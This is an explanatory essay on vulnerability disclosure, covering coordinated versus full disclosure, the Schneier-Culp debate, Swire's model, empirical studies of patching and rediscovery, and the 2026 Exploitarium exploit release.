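# Vulnerability disclosure: when to publish a security flaw and when to keep it secret

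## What vulnerability disclosure is and who takes part

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that someone can use to make the system do something its owner does not permit. Vulnerability disclosure means telling others about such a flaw, whether the company able to repair it, the organisations that run the affected system, or the public. Whoever finds a flaw has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. This is difficult because a description detailed enough to help a defender fix the flaw is usually detailed enough to help an attacker use it. The same decision arises for flaws in operating systems, web browsers, medical devices and, more recently, AI models.

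CERT/CC, in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, boils the practice down to two questions that everyone involved keeps asking: what should I do with this knowledge, and who else needs to know what, and when? A case is over when the answers are "nothing" and "nobody". (CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of flaws; CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure.)

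### The life of a flaw

Suppose that several thousand companies run the same file-sharing server on their own machines. Customers upload compressed archives, and the server unpacks each one into a folder. A researcher notices that the server doesn't check the file names inside an archive. If a name contains a path that leads out of the upload folder, the server writes the file wherever the path leads, possibly over its own program code. Anyone who can upload an archive could then run a program of their choice on the machine. This mistake is common in real software.

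The researcher is the finder, though a finder can also be a team or a search programme that uses AI. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the people who could repair the server don't know about it, or know but have no repair yet. To confirm the flaw, she builds an archive that drops a harmless text file into the wrong folder. Such a demonstration is a proof of concept, which may or may not be useful in an attack. An archive that overwrote the program code and gave a stranger control of the server would be an exploit, meaning code or a procedure that makes use of the flaw. In the formal model of a disclosure case that underlies CERT/CC's *Benchmarking MPCVD*, only the finder knows about the flaw at this point. This starting assumption is convenient but sometimes false, because somebody else may already have found the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery or bug collision.

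The finder writes up the flaw and sends the report privately to the vendor, the usual term for whoever is responsible for fixing the product. In an open-source project, whose code anyone may read and change, that person is the maintainer. The report may include a disclosure deadline, a number of days after which the finder will publish. If she can't find a contact or gets no answer, she can turn to a coordinator, a third party such as CERT/CC that passes reports between finders and vendors.

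An engineer at the vendor tries to reproduce the problem. Some reports go no further, either because they leave out information the engineer needs, as CERT/CC notes, or because the vendor already knows about the problem. Once the engineer has confirmed the flaw, the team has to weigh it against its other work.

The repair, called a patch, is a few lines of code that reject file names pointing outside the folder. Testing takes longer, because the new check must not break the unusual but legitimate archives that customers upload every day. The vendor took the unpacking code from a free library that other companies also use in their products. CERT/CC points out that a flaw in a shared component can require fixes from both the component's author and the vendors who use it. The companies therefore agree on an embargo, a promise among those who know about the flaw to say nothing until a set date.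 Word of the flaw can still leak, and the risk grows with the number of parties and the length of the wait.

On the agreed date the vendors release their patches with short advisories. Each advisory carries a CVE number, a public identifier that ensures everyone is referring to the same flaw. Hardly anybody is safer at that point, because each company that runs the server still has to install the new version, and some will take months. The time between a fix being available and users installing it is called the patch gap. It is dangerous because an attacker can now compare the old and new versions to see what changed. CERT/CC's model separates "fix ready" from "fix deployed", and tracks the second for each organisation that runs the product.

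The finder waits a few weeks for customers to update, then publishes her full account, including the proof of concept. Other finders publish on the day of the release. A public announcement is occasionally unnecessary. According to CERT/CC's *Public Awareness*, if the product has few users and the vendor reaches every affected one, telling them may be enough.

### What each party wants

Many finders want the flaw fixed and credit for finding it. Some want money, which a vendor may offer through a bug bounty, a standing reward for reports. Finders tend to turn away from private reporting when a vendor does nothing. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (2018) lists many vendors' reluctance to acknowledge and fix flaws among the good reasons hackers have had for publishing everything immediately.

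A vendor wants time to fix a flaw and often wants to avoid publicity. The need for time is easy to defend. In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris wrote that even a 1 per cent failure rate in testing could affect millions of the company's customers, and that checking whether an update breaks other products can take longer than checking whether it fixes the flaw. The wish to avoid publicity is harder to reconcile with other people's interests. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* mentions trade secrets and fear of bad press as motives. Companies can be guarded even about their procedures. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026), a study of disclosure in Germany, reports many refusals from press teams to take part, including at companies with a public disclosure programme, where the researchers had expected at least confirmation that the programme existed.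 These refusals are weak evidence of how the companies treat people who report flaws, since a press office may decline a survey even if the security team answers every report.

Users want to be safe without having to think about it, but they differ in how well they can protect themselves. An administrator with time and skill who learned of the archive flaw today could switch off archive uploads this afternoon. Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010) argued, in a later clarification, that after a certain time users should be told enough to disable a service or restrict access to it, as this administrator could. A dentist's practice that runs the same server has nobody to do this, so it depends on the update. Microsoft held that the vast majority of its customers were in the dentist's position. Early publication helps the administrator but puts the dentist's practice at greater risk,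 so a finder who wants to protect users has to consider which users it would protect.

An attacker who has found a flaw himself wants it kept secret, as does a vendor that wants to avoid publicity. According to *Attributing Hacks* (2016), a skilled hacker who attacks websites usually keeps an exploit private while there are plenty of vulnerable sites. When few remain, he often sells the exploit or publishes it for his reputation. After publication, the exploit ends up in ready-made kits for people who could never have written it. These attackers want full details, working code and users who are slow to install patches.

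The coordinator has to keep the finder and the vendor talking. CERT/CC says it aims to let defenders act without adding to attackers' advantage, so it presumes that anyone who reports a flaw means well, and it tries to avoid surprising anyone involved. A coordinator is useful when a dispute breaks out or when many vendors need the same fix, but involving one means that another party knows about the flaw while it is still secret.

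### The finder's four choices

The finder's first option is to tell nobody and hope that no one else finds the flaw. It is hard to know how often no one does because, as CERT/CC observes, such flaws are by definition out of public view. The vendor cannot fix a flaw it does not know about, so the flaw remains there for someone else to find.

The finder can also sell what she knows to someone other than the vendor. Some buyers pass the report on privately to the vendor, and Microsoft counted that kind of sale as an acceptable way to report. Others intend to use the flaw, so they need it to stay unpatched. A vendor may also pay the finder a bounty, but this too can require her silence. According to *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026), most bounty programmes still let the organisation decide whether to make the flaw public, and in private programmes the finder commonly agrees never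 to discuss it.

Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor privately first and the public later, as happened in the file-server story. Most practitioners use the term this way, but *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) reserves it for cases in which an intermediary helps, and calls a private exchange between finder and vendor "direct disclosure". The same paper describes coordinated disclosure as the de facto practice today, and the Open Source Security Foundation recommends it for most open-source projects in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*.

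Full disclosure means publishing all details immediately, without waiting for the vendor, typically with a proof of concept. Its defenders and vendors have argued over it for decades. Some finders notify the vendor on the day they publish or shortly before. Full disclosure is not always hostile, since many open-source projects handle their own security problems in public so that more people can review the flaw and test the fix.

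A finder may make more than one of these choices in turn, such as reporting a flaw privately, hearing nothing for months, and then publishing everything. A middle option is limited disclosure, in which the finder warns the public and suggests workarounds but withholds the technical details. Microsoft asked finders with an unresponsive vendor to try this before publishing everything.

### Why "responsible" gave way to "coordinated"

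In 2010 the private-first approach was commonly called "responsible disclosure". That June Tavis Ormandy, a Google employee, posted details of a Windows flaw to a public mailing list five days after telling Microsoft about it, and was criticized for doing so, as iTnews reported in *Google: Plug critical holes within 60 days*. In July he and his co-writers criticized the name as emotionally loaded in a Google post on disclosure. Calling one procedure "responsible" makes anyone who departs from it look irresponsible. The writers also complained that vendors were invoking the principle to delay repairs, sometimes for years.

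Microsoft proposed the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" later that month. Moussouris credited it to Jake Kouns of the Open Security Foundation, and pointed out that the drafters of an international standard had already removed "responsible" from its title. In Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Matt Thomlinson said that the policy was not a huge departure from the old one, and that publishing details outside it still put customers at unnecessary risk. Microsoft did add a provision for publishing before a patch exists if attacks are under way, reasoning that many independent observers can see an attack. It set no deadline for itself. Dino Dai Zovi, a vulnerability researcher who was glad to see the old term go, told Computerworld that the change was "more evolutionary than revolutionary" and that Microsoft should adopt a time limit as Google had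 (*Drop responsible from bug disclosures Microsoft urges*).

The old name is still used, but its meaning varies. Moussouris used it to mean that the finder tells only the vendor until a patch is out. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* uses it to mean that publication goes ahead after a fixed period, which is close to what Google wanted to replace it with.

Most of the institutions in this field are older than the new name. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since it began in 1988, according to its *CERT Guide to CVD*. The mailing list Bugtraq started in 1993 and published flaws whether or not the vendor had responded. It became inactive in 2021, and the researcher Jonathan Brossard announced its return in August 2026. CVE numbering began in September 1999 with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies,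 issued the first edition of ISO/IEC 29147 in 2014 and the current one in 2018. That standard covers how a vendor receives reports and announces remedies, and its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the work between those two steps.

### The norm as two questions

Most finders now follow a rule of thumb that depends on whether others already know the flaw or could easily find it, and whether a fix can reach users before those others exploit it. If few people could find the flaw, the finder keeps it secret until a fix exists. If many people know it or soon will, secrecy protects users less, and the finder may publish unless a fix is close enough to reach users first.

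Both 2010 policies contained a version of this. Microsoft allowed early publication once attacks had begun. Google supported a shorter deadline where there was evidence that malicious hackers already knew of the flaw, which is an easier condition to meet because a person can know of a flaw without having used it. Neither policy had a provision for a flaw that nobody else is known to have found but that anyone competent would find in a week.

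A flaw can be public, known to attackers or easy to find without meeting the other two conditions. CERT/CC describes a flaw's state with six letters, each capitalized if its condition holds: vendor aware (V), fix ready (F), fix deployed (D), public aware (P), exploit public (X) and attacks observed (A). In *VFdpxA*, a fix is ready but not installed, and attacks have begun although the public is unaware of the flaw. In *VFdPXa*, the fix is also ready but not installed, and the flaw and a working exploit are both public, but nobody has seen an attack. CERT/CC considers an embargo unworkable in either case.

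The sixth condition covers only attacks that have been observed, so it may not be met even when attackers know about the flaw. Microsoft conceded in 2010 that very limited attacks might be happening without its knowledge. None of the six conditions covers how easy a flaw is to find. CERT/CC gives a general caution elsewhere that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too, but this doesn't indicate how soon. The finder of the archive flaw can search the web to learn whether it is public and ask the vendor about signs of attack. For the third condition, she has little to go on except how long the flaw took her to find and the knowledge that other people test archive uploads for exactly this mistake.

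## The arguments for publishing flaws and for keeping them secret

*Full Disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) described the dispute in terms that both sides could accept. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and then technical head of a security company, asked readers to picture a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger is small while nobody knows of the flaw, then grows when someone finds it and again as word spreads. It jumps by orders of magnitude once somebody writes a tool that lets unskilled people exploit the flaw. A patch reduces the danger, but never to zero, because many people don't install it. Schneier called the area under this curve the window of exposure. People who favour secrecy try to reduce that area by keeping the danger low, while those who favour publication try to shorten the time it lasts.

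### The case for publishing

In the early years of computer networks, people who found flaws reported them privately, and CERT/CC published them only once a fix was available. According to Schneier, this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years. Bugtraq and the full-disclosure movement grew out of frustration with this system. The argument for full disclosure depends on three claims, one about attackers, one about vendors and one about users.

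One argument for publishing is that attackers may already know about the flaw. Schneier wrote in 2001 that attackers had sometimes known of a flaw for months or years before the vendor found out, and had passed it around among themselves. Schneier (2008), in *Boston Court's Meddling With "Full Disclosure" Is Unwelcome*, added that secrecy also fails if the research leaks. Google's security team wrote in 2010 that malicious parties often rediscover flaws because they use the same tools and methods as honest researchers. If attackers already know, secrecy only keeps the victims ignorant. But if they don't, publishing the flaw informs them of it. The argument therefore depends on how often attackers already know, and neither Google's post nor Schneier's 2001 essay gives an estimate.

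Advocates of publishing claim that vendors fix flaws quickly only under public pressure. Schneier gave the economic reasoning in a 2007 essay that called full disclosure a "damned good idea". He argued that users bear most of the cost of a flaw, so it is largely an externality for the company that sold the software. The company suffers mainly from bad publicity, so users who want a patch have to make the publicity worse. In Schneier's account, vendors at first ignored private reports. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but held back the details, vendors called it "theoretical". Vendors began to fix flaws only when researchers published the full details.

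One of his examples from 2001 shows how keeping the details private harms customers. The researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but withheld his work because he feared prosecution under American copyright law. Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical and said the system was secure. Prospective buyers could not check either claim, so they had to trust Ferguson or Intel.

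An analysis in the computer press, also called *Full disclosure*, reported the objection that vendors under pressure may rush out patches that don't work. The analysis noted that in June 2001 Microsoft twice had to reissue a patch for its Exchange mail server because an error made servers hang. It is also unclear whether flaws must actually be published to put pressure on vendors. A contributor to Shostack + Friends' *"Faux" Disclosure* argued against Schneier that the threat of disclosure is what makes vendors act. By 2007 Schneier had come close to this view, writing that the threat was almost as good as publication and that private reporting would remain a good idea only as long as the threat was real.

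Supporters of publishing claim that users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw. Schneier argued that people who don't know about it make security decisions with poor information and can only hope that the vendor fixes it before attackers exploit it. The administrator in the file-server example can act on a disclosure, but the dentist's practice is much less able to. Rich (2007) argued in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* that most users are in the dentist's position, and Microsoft made the same argument in 2010.

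Schneier's support for publication had limits. He wanted researchers to give the vendor a few weeks' notice, then publish on the promised date whatever the vendor had done. He thought distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal, but he considered demonstration code necessary to convince vendors and check their patches. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as air traffic control, when the flaws were hard to fix and exploiting them would do serious harm.

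### The case for secrecy

Schneier was answering Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre. Culp (2001) wrote *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* after a year in which five worms (programs that copy themselves from one machine to the next) had caused damage he estimated at billions of dollars. He used "information anarchy" to mean publishing step-by-step instructions for exploiting flaws without regard to how others would use them.

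Culp's main evidence was the code of the worms Code Red, Lion, Sadmind, Ramen and Nimda. They all exploited flaws for which someone had published instructions, and they used the same techniques as the published material, in some cases with the same file names and identical exploit code. Culp accepted that clever criminals could still write worms if everybody stopped publishing instructions. He was concerned about relative novices, who could now build highly destructive programs because somebody else had done the hard part.

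The copied code is good evidence that publication helped the people who wrote the worms. It is weaker evidence against publishing a flaw that has no patch, because Culp himself said that vendors had patched all of these flaws long before the worms appeared, in some cases as much as a year before. Few people had installed the patches, so the worms show that detailed instructions can do great damage between a patch's release and its installation. They are also evidence against the hope that publicity gets users to act, which is the point Culp used them to make.

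Culp denied that administrators need to know how a flaw works. They need the patch or workaround, he wrote, just as a person with a headache needs an aspirin rather than an explanation of headaches. This is probably right for most administrators, but some defenders need details, such as those who write programs that detect vulnerable machines or spot attacks in progress. Culp accepted such tools if only legitimate administrators could use them. Otherwise, he thought it better not to build them.

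He also compared publishing exploit instructions to yelling "fire" in a crowded cinema. Schneier replied that in this case there is a fire, because programmers put the flaw there and it exists whether or not anyone mentions it. A Dutch court reasoned similarly about a researchers' article on a faulty chip made by NXP. It held that the damage came from making and selling the chip, not from publishing the article, in a passage that Schneier quoted with approval in 2008. Both arguments are about who is to blame. They don't settle whether users are safer if the finder waits, since a finder who bears no blame for a flaw can still make it easier to exploit.

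Later critics added arguments about money. Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, called disclosure a marketing ploy that had mainly succeeded in creating a grey market in exploits, according to a notice on Bugtraq (smcalearney (2007), *seeking comments on disclosure articles*). Schneier had complained in 2001 about companies that publish flaws to promote their own products, though he added that a selfish motive doesn't make the information bad. Bejtlich argued in *Security community tools help intruders* that a published exploit saves attackers the expense of research and development and gives defenders more work. He asked people who release offensive tools to also release ways to detect them.

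Large companies and security vendors received Culp's essay well and nearly everyone else panned it, according to The Register's *MS 'Security Framework' is another .NET vulnerability* (2001). Yet Culp and Schneier agreed that the finder should tell the vendor first, and both condemned ready-made attack tools. They disagreed about demonstration code and about what to do when the vendor is slow. Schneier wanted the finder to publish on the promised date. Culp described finders who work with the vendor until the patch is complete, and he set no deadline for it.

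### Two attempts at a middle way

Vendors kept complaining that people who found flaws had never given them a chance, or appealed to an unwritten standard for advance notice. In June 2000, a hacker who called himself rain forest puppy told Bugtraq's readers that he would follow a written policy from then on, and that others could use it or ignore it (rain forest puppy, 2000, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*).

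RFPolicy let the finder publish if the vendor didn't respond within five working days. If the vendor did respond, the finder was to help reproduce the problem and delay publication as long as there were sound reasons to. The October announcement of the second version described it as "Less stringent on timeframes, more stringent on communication" (*RFPolicy v2.0*). The policy thus penalized vendors more for silence than for slowness, which suited finders whose main grievance was that vendors ignored them. It set no rule on how much detail to publish, so the finder could include a working exploit.

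Steve Christey of MITRE, the non-profit organisation that ran CVE, and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake wanted a standard for the whole industry. Christey and Wysopal (2002), in *Responsible Vulnerability Disclosure Process*, submitted a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets the internet's technical standards. It gave duties to everyone involved:

- The vendor must acknowledge a report within 7 days, should send updates every 7 days, and should try to resolve the flaw within 30 days. If it can't, it must give specific reasons.
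- The finder should grant more time to a vendor acting in good faith, and should bring in a coordinator if the vendor is unresponsive or a dispute breaks out.
- After the patch is out, the vendor may ask for a grace period of up to 30 days in which the finder withholds details that would help someone write an exploit.
- Customers should install the patch during the grace period and should not demand a demonstration first.

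The grace period gives users a month to install a patch before the exploit instructions appear, which is meant to address the problem exposed by the worms Culp cited. But Christey and Wysopal warned vendors and customers not to assume that withholding details would prevent an exploit, since the patch itself can reveal the flaw. The 30 days vendors had to produce a fix were a target, which they could miss for good reasons.

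The two men withdrew the draft from the IETF in March 2002 (Fisher, 2002, *Security Proposal in Jeopardy*). The IETF deals with technical protocols, not with how people ought to behave. That July, some finders who felt that Bugtraq had changed for the worse got a new mailing list, named Full Disclosure. Much of the draft survives in current practice, including the acknowledgement, the regular updates and the delay before details are published. But Google's team wrote in 2010 that there was no particular consensus on which policy was safer for users.

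### Kerckhoffs's principle

Defenders of publication often appeal to the slogan "no security through obscurity", which goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. Kerckhoffs held that a cipher system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains it, as long as the key stays secret. He reasoned that an army that loses a cipher machine can change its keys overnight but can't quickly replace every machine, so security should depend only on keeping secret the part that is easy to change.

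Kerckhoffs's principle is a rule for designing systems. Designers who follow it assume that attackers know everything about the product except the keys and passwords, and build accordingly. A product with a serious flaw already falls short of that standard, and the principle doesn't cover what to do for the people using the product today.

Kerckhoffs's principle, applied literally, might even favour keeping a flaw secret for a while. An unpatched flaw is rather like a spare key that fits every copy of the same lock, and nobody who accepts the principle thinks that people should publish keys. But the owner of a lock can change it when a key goes missing, whereas most users can't remove a flaw until the vendor supplies a patch, so there is reason to wait for the patch. Also, an attacker may well find the flaw by studying the program, though he can't work out a good key by studying the lock.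 That is a reason not to wait long, and how long depends on how hard the flaw is to find.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Computer experts say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers say that loose lips sink ships. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, argued that these contradictory slogans can each be right under different conditions.

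He began with two effects of disclosure. It can help attackers by showing them something they would otherwise have missed, and it can help defenders by teaching them what to fix and alerting more of them. Rating each effect as low or high gives four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

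On the attackers' side, the most important factor is how well a hidden defence holds up over time. Swire considered how effective the defence is against a first attack, how many attacks follow, how much attackers learn from each one, and how readily they share what they learn. He rated these factors as high or low without assigning numbers, which is why Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called the model "semi-mathematical".

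His favourite example, from an earlier draft called *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), was a pit covered with leaves. A trespasser is likely to fall in on his first visit. If he gets past, he will step around the pit next time. If he falls in but survives, he can radio his friends, who might post the location on the internet. Each visit makes the secret less valuable. The defender can restore some of its value by digging more pits or moving them at random, so that every attack is again like a first attack. A hidden camera keeps its value longer because a burglar can pass it many times without learning that it exists.

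Secrecy protects a firewall, the filter that decides which traffic may enter a network, less than it protects the pit. Attackers can send the firewall thousands of test messages with almost no effort, note which ones get through, and share the results. A hidden rule might surprise them once, but it can't do them much harm, and they can try again a second later.

Secrecy works least well for mass-market software. An attacker can install the file-sharing server from the earlier example at home and try malformed archives on it without any customer noticing. An attack that works on that copy will work at thousands of companies, because they all run the same code. When discussing his paper on the Full Disclosure list, Swire suggested a program that freezes when someone attacks it. The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected that an attacker can run any program as often as he likes and needs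 only one copy. Swire replied that this objection fails when the software runs only on somebody else's machine and the attacker doesn't have continuous access to it. That exception is important for online services, whose operators can watch for repeated probing and cut it off.

Swire's model doesn't quite match the finder's decision, because it describes a defender hiding a trap rather than a weakness. The same factors matter in both cases, since both depend on how soon attackers learn the secret. However, attackers who can probe a program with little effort won't necessarily find every flaw in it. A large program has far more places to look than anyone has time to test, so a particular flaw may stay hidden for years even though thousands of people are free to search for it. The model explains why secrecy is generally weaker for software than for a military base, but it can't show how weak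 secrecy is for a given flaw.

Swire thought open-source advocates assumed, often wrongly, that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to other people. He drew an analogy with the efficient capital markets hypothesis, the theory that share prices already reflect the available information. If attackers searched software for flaws as thoroughly as traders look for underpriced shares, they would learn nothing new from publication. Secrecy is useful to the extent that their search is less thorough.

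The table also helps explain the norm that finders now follow. A flaw that few people could find and nobody has fixed belongs under information sharing, because the details would help both attackers and defenders. The sensible response is to tell only the defenders who can act on it, which is roughly what a private report to the vendor does. Publishing a flaw that attackers already know helps them little, so it moves up to the open-source case if users can act on the news. Once a patch is ready, most software meets the conditions under which Swire concluded that disclosure does the most good: many independent users, no way of reaching only the friendly ones, and no authority that can make them all install a defence.

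### What the measurements found

Economists have tested two of the disputed claims: that disclosure makes vendors release patches sooner, and that it brings more attacks. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to estimate how public disclosure of a flaw changes the chance that the vendor releases a patch at any given moment.

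Disclosure made a vendor's chance of releasing a patch on any given day nearly two and a half times as high. For example, suppose that chance is a constant 1 per cent while the flaw is secret, so the average wait is 100 days. If publication raises it to 2.5 per cent, the average remaining wait falls to 40 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies.

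This is good support for Schneier's claim about vendors, but flaws that become public early may differ from the rest in unrecorded ways. The data are also from the early 2000s, when many vendors had no routine for handling reports, so publication may speed up a vendor less if it already works to a deadline.

In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang compared attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with one. Their data came from honeypots, decoy computers that exist only to attract and log attacks. On average, the flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks.

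The results were more complicated once the researchers accounted for the time since publication and since the patch. When a flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks at first, but they slowly rose again later. When a patch appeared for a flaw that had been secret, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and fell quickly afterwards.

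This result partly supports both sides. Attacks on secret flaws did occur, so some attackers already knew of them, as Schneier said. The spike after a patch for a secret flaw fits the warning that a patch can reveal the flaw, and supports Culp's worry about users who have not yet installed it. But decoys count attempted attacks and don't measure damage. One targeted attack on a hospital may do more harm than a thousand automatic probes, and decoys probably miss most of the careful attacks for which someone would use a secret flaw.

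News that attackers are using a flaw can attract more attackers. Stewart and Cross (2013) reviewed many cases over many years and found that such news sometimes helped the public defend itself and sometimes encouraged attacks.

### The Exploitarium release

On June 27, 2026, a pseudonymous researcher called "bikini" began publishing exploits for unpatched flaws in open-source projects under the name Exploitarium. Infosecurity reported that the collection grew from about 15 exploits to more than 30 within days, and that the affected software included the Linux kernel, the VLC media player and the file archiver 7-Zip. The researcher confirmed that none of the maintainers had received a warning.

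Bikini had been through coordinated disclosure before and gave two arguments for avoiding it this time. The first was that newcomers learn more from an exploit that works on current software than from an account of a flaw that no longer exists. The second was the traditional case for full disclosure, that publication speeds up patches and limits attackers who may already know about the flaw. The repository carried a warning against malicious use, but when asked, bikini said that of course it would not deter anyone.

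The most serious flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, was in libssh2, a library that other programs use to make encrypted connections. Ethan Andrews, a security analyst, told Infosecurity that attackers were exploiting it. At that time the maintainers had added a fix to their development version but had not finished the official release that most users would wait for.

This resembles what Culp warned about, since working exploit code was public, there was no finished release to install, and attacks were reported. But only one analyst reported the attacks, and the exploit wasn't the only public source of information about the flaw. Another researcher, Tristan Madani, had also reported it, and the security company VulnCheck disclosed it through formal channels and credited him. Attackers could have learned of the flaw from bikini's exploit, VulnCheck's notice or the fix in the public development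 code, and the account doesn't establish which.

Madani's report also supports part of the case for publishing, since it shows that more than one person could find the flaw, but it doesn't show that any attacker had found it before June 27. Maintainers had patched some of the flaws by the time of the report, though there is no way to tell how long they would have taken after private reports. Schneier's economic argument fits this case poorly. It was about companies that left their customers to bear the cost of flaws, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers who earn nothing from the software, and bikini published before they had a chance to fix the flaws.

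Some defenders did benefit, because Andrews wrote and released 44 rules that help security teams detect attacks using the published exploits. The rules require monitoring software and someone to watch it, so they are of little use to a small business such as a dentist's practice. The release may also have done less harm than one would expect from the number of exploits, because Andrews reports that others in the field had dismissed some of the flaws as low-impact noise. Still, the release was irresponsible by Schneier's own guidelines, which call for advance notice to the vendor.

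The strongest point in bikini's favour may be how the flaws were found. Bikini reported searching the code with an OpenAI model and checking the results by hand, and wrote that such work doesn't require a state-of-the-art model. If that is right, many other people could have found the same flaws with tools they already had, and keeping the flaws secret would have protected users for less time than secrecy once did. Bikini's account is the only evidence for this, and the repository doesn't show how many others were looking.

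## How to tell whether a flaw is already known to others

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only as long as no attacker knows about it. A finder who gives a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw assumes that no attacker has already found it or will find it in that time. Bikini's remark that ordinary AI models could find the Exploitarium flaws implies that this assumption is often false.

It also matters whether the other finders are attackers or honest researchers. According to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the value of a report depends partly on whether attackers would exploit the flaw before another honest finder reported it. Researchers can count how often honest finders report the same flaw, but they can rarely see what attackers have found.

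### A simple model of rediscovery

The simplest model assumes that other people find the flaw at random, at a steady average rate *r*. The chance that nobody has found it after a time *t* is exp(−*rt*), because each further day without a find multiplies that chance by the same factor. The chance that at least one person has found it is therefore

1 − exp(−*rt*).

If others find a flaw once every two years on average, the rediscovery rate *r* is 0.5 a year, and the chance of rediscovery within six months is 1 − exp(−0.25), or about 22 per cent.

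Studies usually give the share of flaws that someone else rediscovers within a year. A rate of 5.7 per cent a year is about 1.4 per cent over 90 days, and a rate of 20 per cent a year is about 5 per cent. At either rate, a finder who waits 90 days will usually still be the only one who knows about the flaw.

This calculation starts on the day the finder discovers the flaw, but someone else may have found it earlier. If the flaw has been in a program for five years and others find 5.7 per cent of such flaws each year, the chance that somebody found it before she did is about 25 per cent. An honest person would probably have reported it, and the vendor would probably have fixed it. So anyone who found it earlier and left it in place is more likely than usual to have wanted to use it.

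### Estimates from before AI tools

Eric Rescorla argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) that finding and patching flaws did little good in the long run, as Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) recount in *Taking Stock*. His argument holds only if rediscovery is rare. If attackers would almost never have found a particular flaw, patching it protects hardly anyone, and the patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

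Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, answered Rescorla with data. He counted the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for which the company credited more than one finder. There were 14, just under 8 per cent of the total, which is low but not negligible. The figure could be too high because people who shared credit may have worked together, or too low because a second finder had only a short time to earn credit. Ozment also estimated how quickly the OpenBSD operating system was running out of flaws, but he later replaced that analysis with one based on more data, which showed a later and slower decline.

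Other early estimates were similar or lower. In 2013, Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner calculated an average of 4.6 per cent for Chrome. In 2015, Katie Moussouris and Michael Siegel presented a simulation that gave 9 per cent for immature software and less than 1 per cent for mature software. No formal paper had described the simulation's method when Herr and colleagues reviewed it in 2017.

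Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 207 flaws spanning 14 years for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). A private research group gave them access to the flaws, which they believed were fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7 per cent of such flaws in a year, and less than 1 per cent within 90 days. The average flaw stayed out of public view for 6.9 years after the group found it. A quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017).

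The lifetimes RAND reported roughly fit a simple model in which flaws become public at a steady rate and stay secret for 6.9 years on average. Under that model, a quarter would be public within 2.0 years and a quarter would still be secret after 9.6. But about 13.5 per cent of the flaws still secret would become public each year, more than twice the headline figure of 5.7 per cent. A flaw can become public without being independently rediscovered, which may explain part of the difference. Herr and Ablon (2017), in *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, also warned that the choice of time interval can change the percentage significantly. The 5.7 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide at best.

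### The Harvard study and its correction

Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, then at Harvard, used vendors' own records to measure how often flaws are rediscovered. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it before it became public. In July 2017 they estimated, from more than 4,300 flaws, that 15 to 20 per cent are rediscovered within a year, according to the security news site Naked Security.

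People still often quote that range, but the researchers corrected it within months. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's database. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of those duplicates, and others were repeat reports from the same person. The researchers checked the Chrome records by hand and published lower figures in October.

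| Software | Period | Flaws in the sample | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The sample contains only flaws of high or critical severity, except that it also includes medium-severity flaws in OpenSSL, an encryption library. Less serious flaws may be rediscovered more often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, told the researchers that 16.9 per cent of its most severe flaws had a second finder, compared with 28.1 per cent in the next category down.

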